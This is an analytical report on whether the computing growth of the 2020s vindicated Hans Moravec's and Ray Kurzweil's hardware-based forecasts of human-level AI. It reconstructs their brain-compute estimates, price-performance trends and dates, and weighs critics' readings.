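# Did the growth of computing in the 2020s prove the early hardware forecasters of human-level AI right?

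## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

Between the 1970s and the 2000s, a few technologists tried to predict the date of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does, then extended the trend in falling computing prices to find when a machine that fast would be cheap. In this report, "hardware extrapolation" refers to this method. Its best-known users were the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the AI itself in that decade.

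Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, then turned out to depend heavily on computing power, and opinion about when human-level AI would arrive moved closer to the early hardware forecasters' dates. In March 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander described a discussion in which the predicted dates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026).

Writers disagree about how much credit the early hardware forecasts deserve. Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, judged that forecasts like Moravec's "are holding up" and called this a vindication. Samuel Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, concluded that people who bet against Moravec have tended to miss the large trends in AI. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dismissed attempts to predict when AI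 will arrive from facts about biology as a "trick that never works". Carl Shulman, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, thought Moravec's methods were looking good for such a hard problem, but that AI was years behind Moravec's schedule.

Branwen and Shulman are both friendly to Moravec but disagree on whether AI was running on time. Their verdicts predate ChatGPT. Outright doubt has persisted through the boom that followed. In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power".

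Moravec built mobile robots, first as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University. His early vision programs needed a much faster computer than the laboratory's mainframe, and he came to think that AI's main shortage was computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

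Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, forecast in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can do. He also predicts that in 2045 machine intelligence will vastly exceed all human intelligence and merge with it, which he calls the Singularity. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), the interviewer asked him why he had got it right when others had not, and he answered that he had a graph of the cost of computing.

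### Speed, price and the two costs of an AI model

Moravec measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very small step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result at a specified place in memory (Moravec 1999, *Rise of the Robots*). Apple's iBook, a $1,600 laptop in 1999, ran at more than 500 MIPS. Moravec's figure for the human brain was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

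AI researchers now usually measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number it performs each second. Many instructions only move data, so an instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP. People who compare brains with computers mostly treat the two as interchangeable because their other uncertainties are much larger.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. The iBook provided a little over 300 MIPS per $1,000. By Moravec's account, $1,000 bought one MIPS in 1990. Those two figures imply that price-performance doubled about every thirteen months through the 1990s.

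Moore's law is narrower than this trend, though many people use the name for both. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, which Quiggin gives as every eighteen months to two years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil called Moore's law just one of the "paradigms" that have made computing cheaper, and counted four before it. His forecasts rest on the longer trend in price, so the relevant measure is how much computing a dollar buys. That could keep rising after the shrinking of transistors slows, if chips get cheaper or faster in some other way, and it could stop rising even as transistors get smaller.

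All these figures describe a machine at work, but creating an AI model also takes computation. This process, called training, adjusts the model's internal numbers using a huge body of examples, and training compute is the total number of operations it takes. Runtime compute is what the finished model uses to do a task.

GPT-3 took far more computation to train than it takes to run. Gwern gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the amount a machine doing 10^15 operations per second would complete in 3,640 days. That is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and it cost roughly $5 million. The finished model could write a hundred pages for a few pennies' worth of electricity. A computer with the speed Moravec assigned to the brain would need about a century to repeat the training, if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

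Moravec did foresee the split between training a mind and running one. In his 1998 paper, he described big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything a robot could carry, which would do the learning once so that the makers could copy the result into any number of robots. But the date he forecast was for the cheap machine that would run the result, and his figure of 100 million MIPS is an estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind, not of the number of operations needed to train one.

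### The argument as a formula

With the detail removed, a hardware extrapolation comes down to one line:

arrival year = start year + doubling time × log2(computing needed ÷ computing available at the start)

The logarithm counts doublings. If the machine has to become eight times faster, log2(8) is 3, and the wait is three doubling times.

High-end desktop computers reached 1,000 MIPS in about 1999. Moravec's requirement was 100,000 times higher, which is 16.6 doublings. In his 1998 paper, he put the doubling time at two years in the period after the Second World War, eighteen months in the 1980s, and about twelve months in the late 1990s. The table shows the dates the formula gives for each doubling time, both for his requirement and if the brain needs ten or a thousand times more computing than he thought.

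| Doubling time | Moravec's requirement | Ten times more | A thousand times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 24 months | 2032 | 2039 | 2052 |

A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only three to seven years. This is much of the method's appeal, because nobody knows how many computer operations match a brain. In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec makes this defence, reckoning that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. But the defence depends on computing power doubling quickly. An error in the doubling time multiplies the entire wait, so going from twelve months to twenty-four adds more than sixteen years even if the brain estimate is perfect.

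The formula has no term for software. This was the main objection to Moravec's view when he was a student, and it came from his adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil granted that software matters as much as hardware and expected it to arrive later, since programmers can develop it only once they have fast machines.

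Yudkowsky bases a sharper objection on this gap. He argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Only the first can go on a graph. The "computing needed" in the formula therefore falls as knowledge improves, at a rate no one has measured, so it is not a constant that anyone could measure from a brain.

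The formula also depends on a choice of budget, because it tracks how much computing a fixed sum buys. Moravec chose $1,000 because he reasoned that a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. A developer willing to spend $1 billion instead of $1,000 gets a million times the computing at once, equal to twenty doublings, or twenty to forty years of waiting at the rates in the table. Moravec himself had estimated in the 1970s that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer as powerful as the brain in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

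The last omission is the delay between having a machine and using it well. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Branwen argued that Moravec treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite for serious research and never committed himself to how long that research would take. This is a fair reading of the 1998 paper's main prediction. It also makes the prediction harder to disprove, because it leaves a date for the hardware but none for human-level AI.

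### Six questions inside one word

Anyone who calls the forecasters "vindicated" is answering several questions at once. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) had already addressed three of them separately: how much processing power the brain has, when hardware would match it, and how the software could be created.

1. Was the price curve right? This asks whether a fixed sum came to buy as much computing as the forecaster said it would, by the year he gave.
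2. Was the requirement right? Brain-equivalent computing, the computer speed someone judges enough to do what a brain does, may be far from what AI uses in practice, either to train a model or to run it.
3. Did computing cause the progress? Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". If better methods did most of the work, the price curve could be accurate and explain little.
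4. Is the date right? The answer depends on what was supposed to arrive. Kurzweil's 2029 is a date for a computer that can do anything a human can do. Moravec's 2020s is a date for hardware, and the summary printed with his 1999 article gave robot brains until 2050 to start rivalling human intelligence.
5. Was the route right? Moravec, in *Robots*, expected successive generations of robots to climb from mammal-like learning, through the mental level of small primates, to humanlike reasoning. GPT-3 has no body and learned from text on the internet.
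6. Could a right date be luck? A forecaster who gives a wide range, or whose errors happen to cancel, can hit the year with a bad argument.

A forecaster can pass some of these tests and fail others. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's 1988 book projected supercomputers capable of 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. They arrived early. Moravec noted in 2004 that several machines already exceeded that speed, including one that Virginia Tech had just built for about six million dollars. Human-level AI did not arrive with them, and Yudkowsky counts this as a failed forecast of AI around 2010. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Branwen replied that Moravec had dated only the hardware. Others thought he had forecast AI too, but for a later or less definite date. Paul Christiano read the book as predicting it somewhere between 2010 and 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo took it to mean that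 machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

The same split appears in a more recent forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report based on biological anchors, which are estimates of how much computing AI needs, drawn from a brain, a lifetime or evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Alexander later credited Cotra with getting the importance of scale right and predicting the current boom, but he no longer found a date centred on the 2050s plausible. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than the report predicted, and once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. If AI arrived around 2030, his guess would be closer than the report's median, even though he rejected its method outright.

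## What Hans Moravec forecast and how he calculated it

Moravec first predicted a date for thinking machines in 1976 and made his last major forecast in his 1999 book *Robot*. Between the two, he increased his estimate of the computing a human mind needs by a factor of about 100 and moved his predicted date from the 1980s to around 2040. Whether he was right depends a good deal on which forecast one looks at.

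### The essays of 1976 to 1978

At Stanford, Moravec worked on a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. AI laboratories of the 1970s mostly used the PDP-10, which ran at about one MIPS, and his program needed several minutes of computing for each frame. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec calculated how far such a machine fell short of human vision.

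The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated its signal as a million-pixel image, and he assumed the eye processes ten images a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point. If every layer does as much computing as those in the retina, human vision performs a thousand operations on each image, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 running efficient code took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then cut the gap tenfold, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, and concluded that matching human vision would take about 100,000 PDP-10s.

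The figure depended heavily on how the machines were programmed and wired. In interpreted Lisp, which was easier to write but slower to run, the same job would take 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. It would take far fewer if their components were rewired specially for vision. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a less technical version that he revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) added that a single PDP-10's worth of parts might be enough.

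His other estimate covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which comes to 40 trillion bits a second. He rated the PDP-10 at 8.5 million bits a second and put the ratio at about a million. The ratio is actually nearly five million, but he wanted only a rough magnitude.

Moravec based his date on the falling price of computers. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five, because manufacturers were about to put cheap processors into stoves, televisions and cars, and then tenfold over the five after that. He therefore forecast that $1 million would buy enough computing to match a human in about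 1986. At the usual rate, prices would not have fallen that far until 1991.

In the less technical essay, Moravec asked readers to suppose that software kept pace with hardware, so that machines able to think as well as humans "begin to appear in 10 years". Fifteen years after that, they would cost as little as a pocket calculator. Counting from 1976, those dates are 1986 and 2001.

Both forecasts failed, because of hardware as well as software. Moravec's forecast required $1,000 to buy the computing power of several hundred PDP-10s by 1986. By his own later figures, $1,000 in 1990 bought one MIPS, roughly the power of a single PDP-10.

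### *Mind Children*, 1988

Moravec based his first book, *Mind Children*, on a much longer price record. He spent months in libraries working out how much computation a dollar had bought over the previous century, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an interview he gave in April 2026. His record covered clerks with pen and paper, then mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and silicon chips.

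Moravec now estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 is ten-thousandfold, or 13.3 doublings of price-performance, which over twenty years means one doubling every eighteen months.

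The relevant section of the book is titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. Elsewhere, Moravec described a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, around 2038. It would reason far better than humans, and perceive and move about as well as we do.

### The retina calculation of 1998

Ten years later, Moravec explained his estimate of the brain's computing power in enough detail for others to check. He started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job.

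Each of the million fibres leaving the retina reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection. The retina handles about ten images a second, and the brain is about 100,000 times its size, so the sum is:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the brain

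Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to match the retina changed little between 1976 and 1998. A one-MIPS computer that takes 160 seconds to process a million pixels, as in his earlier estimate, uses about 160 instructions per pixel, close to the 100 he assumed in 1998. He changed the multiplier much more. In the 1970s he multiplied one layer's work by a thousand to cover the visual system, and by 1998 he was multiplying the retina's work by 100,000 to cover the whole brain. His estimate of the computing power needed for a human mind rose from roughly 1 million MIPS in 1976 to 10 million in 1988 and 100 million in 1998.

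The multiplier is also the weakest part of the calculation. Moravec scaled by volume, assuming that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. But by his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate, and he gave no reason in the 1998 paper for preferring volume.

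He also assumed that people would learn to write efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His figure works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second, so a cell-by-cell copy of a brain would probably need more computing power than he estimated.

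### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec looked to chess for support for his estimate. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used special-purpose chips to examine 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That was one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only one-thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, because the brain had not evolved for the game. If so, the near equality of the two players was consistent with the estimate Moravec had based on the retina.

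This is weak support because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, so Moravec could choose whatever efficiency made the numbers match. If the retina calculation had given 10 billion MIPS, an efficiency of one in 3,000 would have sounded about as plausible.

Deep Blue and Kasparov also played chess differently. Deep Blue's builders said that they had not designed it to think like a human and that it relied above all on speed. Its instruction count measures the computation needed to play chess by that method, which may have little to do with the computation behind Kasparov's thinking. A more efficient program could play equally well with fewer instructions, and the same check would then give a lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

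The match was evidence against the belief that early computers had been fast enough for human-level AI. Chess programs went from terrible play to the world championship only after forty years and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. That makes a requirement of one MIPS for human-level AI look far too low, but it doesn't help much in choosing between estimates of 1 million and 10 billion MIPS.

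Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's speed against its memory. He guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, which would give the brain 100 million megabytes. Computers had long carried about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so the brain's memory seemed to match his speed estimate. But he pointed out that people configure computers to respond on a human timescale. The ratio therefore partly reflects what customers want.

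### From the requirement to a date

According to Moravec, individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching his requirement of 100 million MIPS meant a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. The table shows when that would happen under each of the three doubling times he reported for different periods. The middle row uses his requirement, and the rows on either side show the dates if it was a hundred times too high or too low.

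| Computing the brain needs | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10 billion MIPS | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

A hundredfold error in the computing requirement moves the date by about seven years at the fastest pace of hardware growth and thirteen at the slowest. An error that large is realistic, because Moravec's own requirement rose by about that much between 1976 and 1998, and scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have lowered it by the same factor.

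The starting point is uncertain too. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec put personal computers in 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, and the ones AI researchers used cost a few thousand dollars, not $1,000. Starting from 100 MIPS in 1997 gives dates of 2017, 2027 and 2037.

Moravec wrote that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He claimed to be extending "the present rate", a doubling every twelve months, but at that rate home computers would go from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million in 2016. Reaching that level in 2025 instead requires an average doubling time of about eighteen months, the pace implicit in *Mind Children*.

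He didn't explain the difference. He thought his graph hinted at even faster growth, and he expected existing techniques to produce chips with more than 100,000 MIPS within about a decade. That would leave only ten doublings to complete in some twenty years. So the published forecast left a lot of room for a slowdown, although he gave no sign of expecting one.

### *Robot* and its four generations

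While Moravec was preparing *Robot*, an interviewer pointed out that in 1988 he had put human-level robots forty years away, and that ten years later they were still forty years away. The interviewer asked whether this was going to be like fusion power (Robot Books, *Interview with Hans Moravec*, 1998).

Moravec replied that the hardware date had moved closer, from 2030 in *Mind Children* to about 2025 in *Robot*. His new requirement was at the top of the range he had given in 1988. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, raising the requirement tenfold should have delayed the date by about five years, but computers had improved so quickly that the date came forward by five years instead. He said he had also cut the price at which a robot's computer would be commercially viable from $10,000 to $1,000, though the 2030 forecast in *Mind Children* was already for a $1,000 machine.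 The hardware date looks steady across the two books partly because faster growth offset the higher requirement.

Moravec expected working robots to follow a slower schedule. He forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, and allowed ten years for each step. He had been giving similar dates for some time. Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism*, an article for *Wired*, that Moravec expected general-purpose robots by 2010 and human-level intelligence by 2040. Elon University's collection of old predictions records from the same article that the third generation, able to plan ahead, was due by 2030. By around 2040, Moravec expected there to be "no job that people can do better than robots".

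Moravec called this pace "rather leisurely" in the 1998 interview. He said humanlike robots would probably take another forty years (until about 2038) if the work were left to him, but "vigorous young developers" might build them in less than thirty (before 2028). In the 1998 paper he gave a longer timeline, expecting machines to match people even in their strongest skills, such as movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, or by about 2048.

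### 2010, 2028 or 2040

The dispute over what Moravec predicted is mostly about his book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky read it as forecasting human-level AI for around 2010, which Christiano thought was an uncharitable reading and probably a mistake. Yudkowsky's reading has spread. For example, *Hans Moravec*, an index of mentions of Moravec on Astral Codex Ten, includes the statement that he "predicted human-level AI by 2010".

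Yudkowsky reasons that if AI lacks only computing power, it should arrive with the first machine that has enough, whatever the machine costs. Moravec argued this way in the 1970s, when he supposed that thinking machines would appear as soon as a million-dollar computer could match a brain, and that cheap ones would follow fifteen years later. The same reasoning gives a date of 2010 when applied to the prices in *Mind Children*.

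By 1998 Moravec had explicitly rejected the idea that AI would arrive as soon as supercomputers were powerful enough. He expected them to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but he still tied the arrival of AI to $1,000 machines. Yudkowsky has suggested that Moravec revised his argument after ten more years had made his earlier forecast look less likely.

The text of the 1988 book is evidence against a forecast of 2010. Its heading puts human equivalence forty years away, and its picture of a robot colleague is set fifty years ahead. The interviewer who brought up fusion power in 1998 was trying to show that Moravec's dates kept slipping, and he also remembered the earlier forecast as forty years. A forecast of 2010 would have supported his point much better.

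The case for 2028 is stronger, but it is unclear what was supposed to happen that year. Kokotajlo looked through the book and found a forecast that a personal computer would match the brain's computing power. Other commenters took the heading to mean human-level machines. So did the 1998 interviewer, and Moravec did not correct him. But Moravec's answer was about when there would be "sufficient computer power for practical human-level AI", which is a forecast about hardware.

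The 2040 date comes from the robot schedule of the 1990s. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), Gwern planned to ask him whether AI was ahead of his famous forecast of human-level AI "by roughly 2040". In another question, Gwern called the 1988 forecast of computer prices remarkably accurate, so the two appear in the list as separate predictions. Gwern compiled the list quickly with the help of language models, so it is weak evidence of a considered reading, but the date matches Moravec's own statements. Moravec has not settled the matter since. In Huxiu's account of the 2026 interview, he said that AI was broadly on track and would not take long, but the account gives no year.

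| Text | Computing needed | Hardware date | Date for working human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, 1976–78 | about 1 million MIPS | about 1986, for $1 million | about 1986, if software kept pace |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 million MIPS | before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | about 2038; 2028 on some readings |
| Paper, 1998 | 100 million MIPS | before 2030, for $1,000 | about 2048 |
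| *Robot*, 1999, and interview | 100 million MIPS | about 2025, for $1,000 | about 2040; before 2028 at the fastest |

It is fair to hold Moravec to his hardware forecast of 100 million MIPS in a $1,000 computer by about 2025, or 2030 at the latest, because he stated the speed, price and date clearly enough to check. For working AI, the fair date is about 2040, which he gave repeatedly in the 1990s and which fits the half-century he had allowed in 1988.

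Moravec committed much less firmly to a date for human-level AI than to one for the hardware. His 1998 remarks alone give dates ranging from before 2028 to about 2048. The claim that he predicted human-level AI for 2028 relies on either an ambiguous heading or the fastest case he would allow. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, that would be about ten years earlier than he forecast in *Robot* and more than forty years later than he proposed as a student.

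## Ray Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 and their restatement in 2024

Kurzweil committed to specific years more clearly than Moravec did. He first gave 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he added 2045, and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). But over those 25 years he changed what he expected to happen in each year and several of the numbers behind the dates.

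### The forecast of 1999

Moravec scaled up from the retina, whereas Kurzweil counted the brain's connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at every connection:

100 billion × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

That is 200 times Moravec's figure, if one instruction counts as one calculation. Kurzweil thought his estimate was on the high side and noted that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower.

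He then worked out when that speed would be cheap. In 1997, $2,000 bought specialised neural-network chips that performed about 2 billion connection calculations a second. He expected this speed to double every year, reaching 1.7 × 10^16 in 2020 after 23 doublings. He described the result as the power of a $1,000 computer, but his starting figure was for $2,000 of chips, so $1,000 would buy that speed in 2021. An ordinary $1,000 personal computer would not reach it until 2025. He preferred 2020 because he expected most computing to be neural by then.

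Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 was that a machine would pass the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Turing left the rules vague, so Kurzweil specified a "valid" test. He expected that by 2019 there would be many reports of computers passing, but under rules too lax to convince informed observers.

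Kurzweil has since described his 2029 prediction more broadly. In the Science Friday interview, he said he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI (artificial general intelligence), "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has made the broader claim repeatedly. MIT Libraries (2011) summarised the 2005 book as predicting a different achievement for 2029, the successful reverse engineering of the human brain.

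These are different achievements. A program could fool judges over text without being able to repair a boiler, and engineers could build it without understanding the brain. Kurzweil still thinks the Turing test is a demanding standard. Judges would recognise a machine that instantly solved any maths problem, so he expects the first machine to pass to be hiding abilities far beyond those of the best humans in most fields. That is plausible, because judges can probe for any weakness, and a machine would need to be strong in almost every field to pass. The test still covers only what a person can show through text.

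### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2020 but computing to keep getting cheaper. In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), he described plotting 49 well-known computing devices from the previous century. He found that exponential growth had begun with electromechanical calculators and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors before the integrated circuit. He expected three-dimensional chips to take over once flat chips reached their limits.

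Kurzweil explains this pattern with his "law of accelerating returns". Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each advance makes the next one easier. He goes further than Moore's law by predicting that when one technology reaches its limits, another will replace it and the price of computing will keep falling. He applies the same idea to DNA sequencing, biological evolution and technical progress as a whole.

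He also thought the growth was speeding up. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that the computer speed a given amount of money could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he claimed that the rate of progress in general doubles every decade, so that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first years. The total is about 20,000 if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. But progress has no agreed unit, so no one can check this doubling as they could check a price.

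In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil put the argument into equations. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c1 and c2 are constants:

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge, and the second makes knowledge grow at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they imply that both grow exponentially. If the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

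The conclusion follows from the equations, but the equations assume what is in dispute. They take it that twice the computing power always yields knowledge twice as fast. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, doubling the computing power will less than double the rate of discovery, and growth will be slower than exponential. Only the historical record can settle this, and Kurzweil fitted a curve to his data on 20th-century machines:

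calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

This gives 10^16 in 2023 and 10^26 in 2049. It also implies that the doubling time shrinks from about fourteen months in 2005 to about eight months in 2045, an acceleration nobody had yet observed.

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a critical post on the 2005 book, complained that Kurzweil seemed to have cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that broke his law. This criticism weakens his reason for extending the price record for computers beyond Moore's law, because the extension relies on there being a general law, but it does not affect the record itself. Quiggin, in his review, simply took Moore's law to be the key to the argument.

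### Ten years for the software

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do, and that simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19. He expected $1,000 of hardware to reach the lower figure by around 2020 and allowed about another decade for the software.

The price curve therefore gives 2020, and the further wait until 2029 reflects Kurzweil's judgement about software. He supported this judgement with the rapid growth of brain-scanning data, from which he expected engineers to learn how intelligence works. But as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out, he never measured this progress in years or compared its speed with that of hardware. He had good reason to think that software would improve, but little basis for saying it would take ten years rather than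 five or thirty.

The hardware year also varies. The fitted curve in the appendix puts it at 2023, three years later than the main text, and Kurzweil had already published that date in an essay by 2004, according to A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004). Adding a decade to 2023 gives 2033, but Kurzweil kept his forecast at 2029.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

For the Singularity, Kurzweil compared the computers that the world would make in one year with all human brains put together. He assumed 10 billion people at 10^16 calculations per second each, or 10^26 in total. The world was spending more than $10^11 a year on computing in 2005, and he expected that to reach $10^12 by 2030. In the early 2030s, by his estimate, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so:

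10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second added in a year

On these numbers, a single year's new machines would match the whole human race. Kurzweil said this would not yet be the Singularity, because it would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He put the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26:

10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second added in a year

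This is a billion times the 10^26 he assigned to all human brains. The multiplication is correct, but its inputs differ in kind. He extrapolated the price of computing and annual spending from trends. His figure of 10^16 for one brain is an estimate that better neuroscience might confirm or correct. He stipulated the requirement for a billionfold excess, and no measurement could show that it is right. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might work as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened, but sees no reason why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough.

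Growth also has to speed up sharply to reach the date. Going from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 requires a doubling every five months, whereas Kurzweil gave the pace in 2005 as one doubling a year. He said that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could raise the 2032 figure to 10^20, but that would still require a doubling every eight months. Even the accelerating curve in his appendix reaches only 2.4 × 10^24 for $1,000 in 2045, so the year's new machines would have 24 million times the capacity of all human brains.

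The table shows how much the date depends on the threshold. It gives the year in which annual production of computing would reach various multiples of the capacity of all human brains, with spending fixed at $1 trillion a year. One column uses the appendix's curve, and the other assumes a doubling every year from 10^17 in 2032.

| New computing per year, compared with all human brains | Appendix curve | Doubling every year |
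|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2034 | 2042 |
| A million times | 2042 | 2052 |
| A billion times | 2049 | 2062 |

Changing the threshold alone moves the date by 23 years in one column and 30 in the other. AI Impacts raises the smaller problem that Kurzweil counted the machines made in a year instead of all those in use. This would make little difference if computers last only a few years.

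Kurzweil responded to the objection that exponential growth always ends by calculating what physics allows. He found that a one-kilogram computer could perform about 10^42 calculations per second without giving off much heat, which is far more than his forecast requires. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks 10^26 calculations per second is impossible, but it doesn't help in judging whether someone will sell that much computing for $1,000 by the 2040s.

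### What changed in the 2024 book

*The Singularity Is Nearer* updates Kurzweil's price chart. He calculated that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 and now gave the doubling time as sixteen months. The annual doubling he described in 2005 would have produced a gain of about 260,000 times over eighteen years. He still concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

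The slower pace would delay the Singularity, as he defined it in 2005, by about three decades. On Science Friday, he said that the latest machine on his chart performed 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. If that figure doubled every sixteen months from 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in about 2076.

By 2024 he was defining the Singularity differently. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain responsible for higher thought, to computers in the cloud. The added computing would at first give each person thousands of times the capacity of their biological brain, and by 2045 many millions of times. He no longer bases the date on the computer industry's yearly output, and the multiple has dropped from a billion to millions.

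The new definition is easier to meet, but how much easier depends on the estimate for the brain. With the 2005 figure of 10^16 calculations per second, a millionfold extension of one mind takes 10^22, which $1,000 would buy in about 2058 at the new pace. In the radio interview, though, Kurzweil said he had assumed that matching human abilities would take only "about a trillion calculations per second" (10^12). A millionfold extension of that would cost $1,000 in about 2040. He put no price on the cloud connection, so neither year is his forecast. His date of 2045 falls between them, and the definition doesn't specify which estimate to use.

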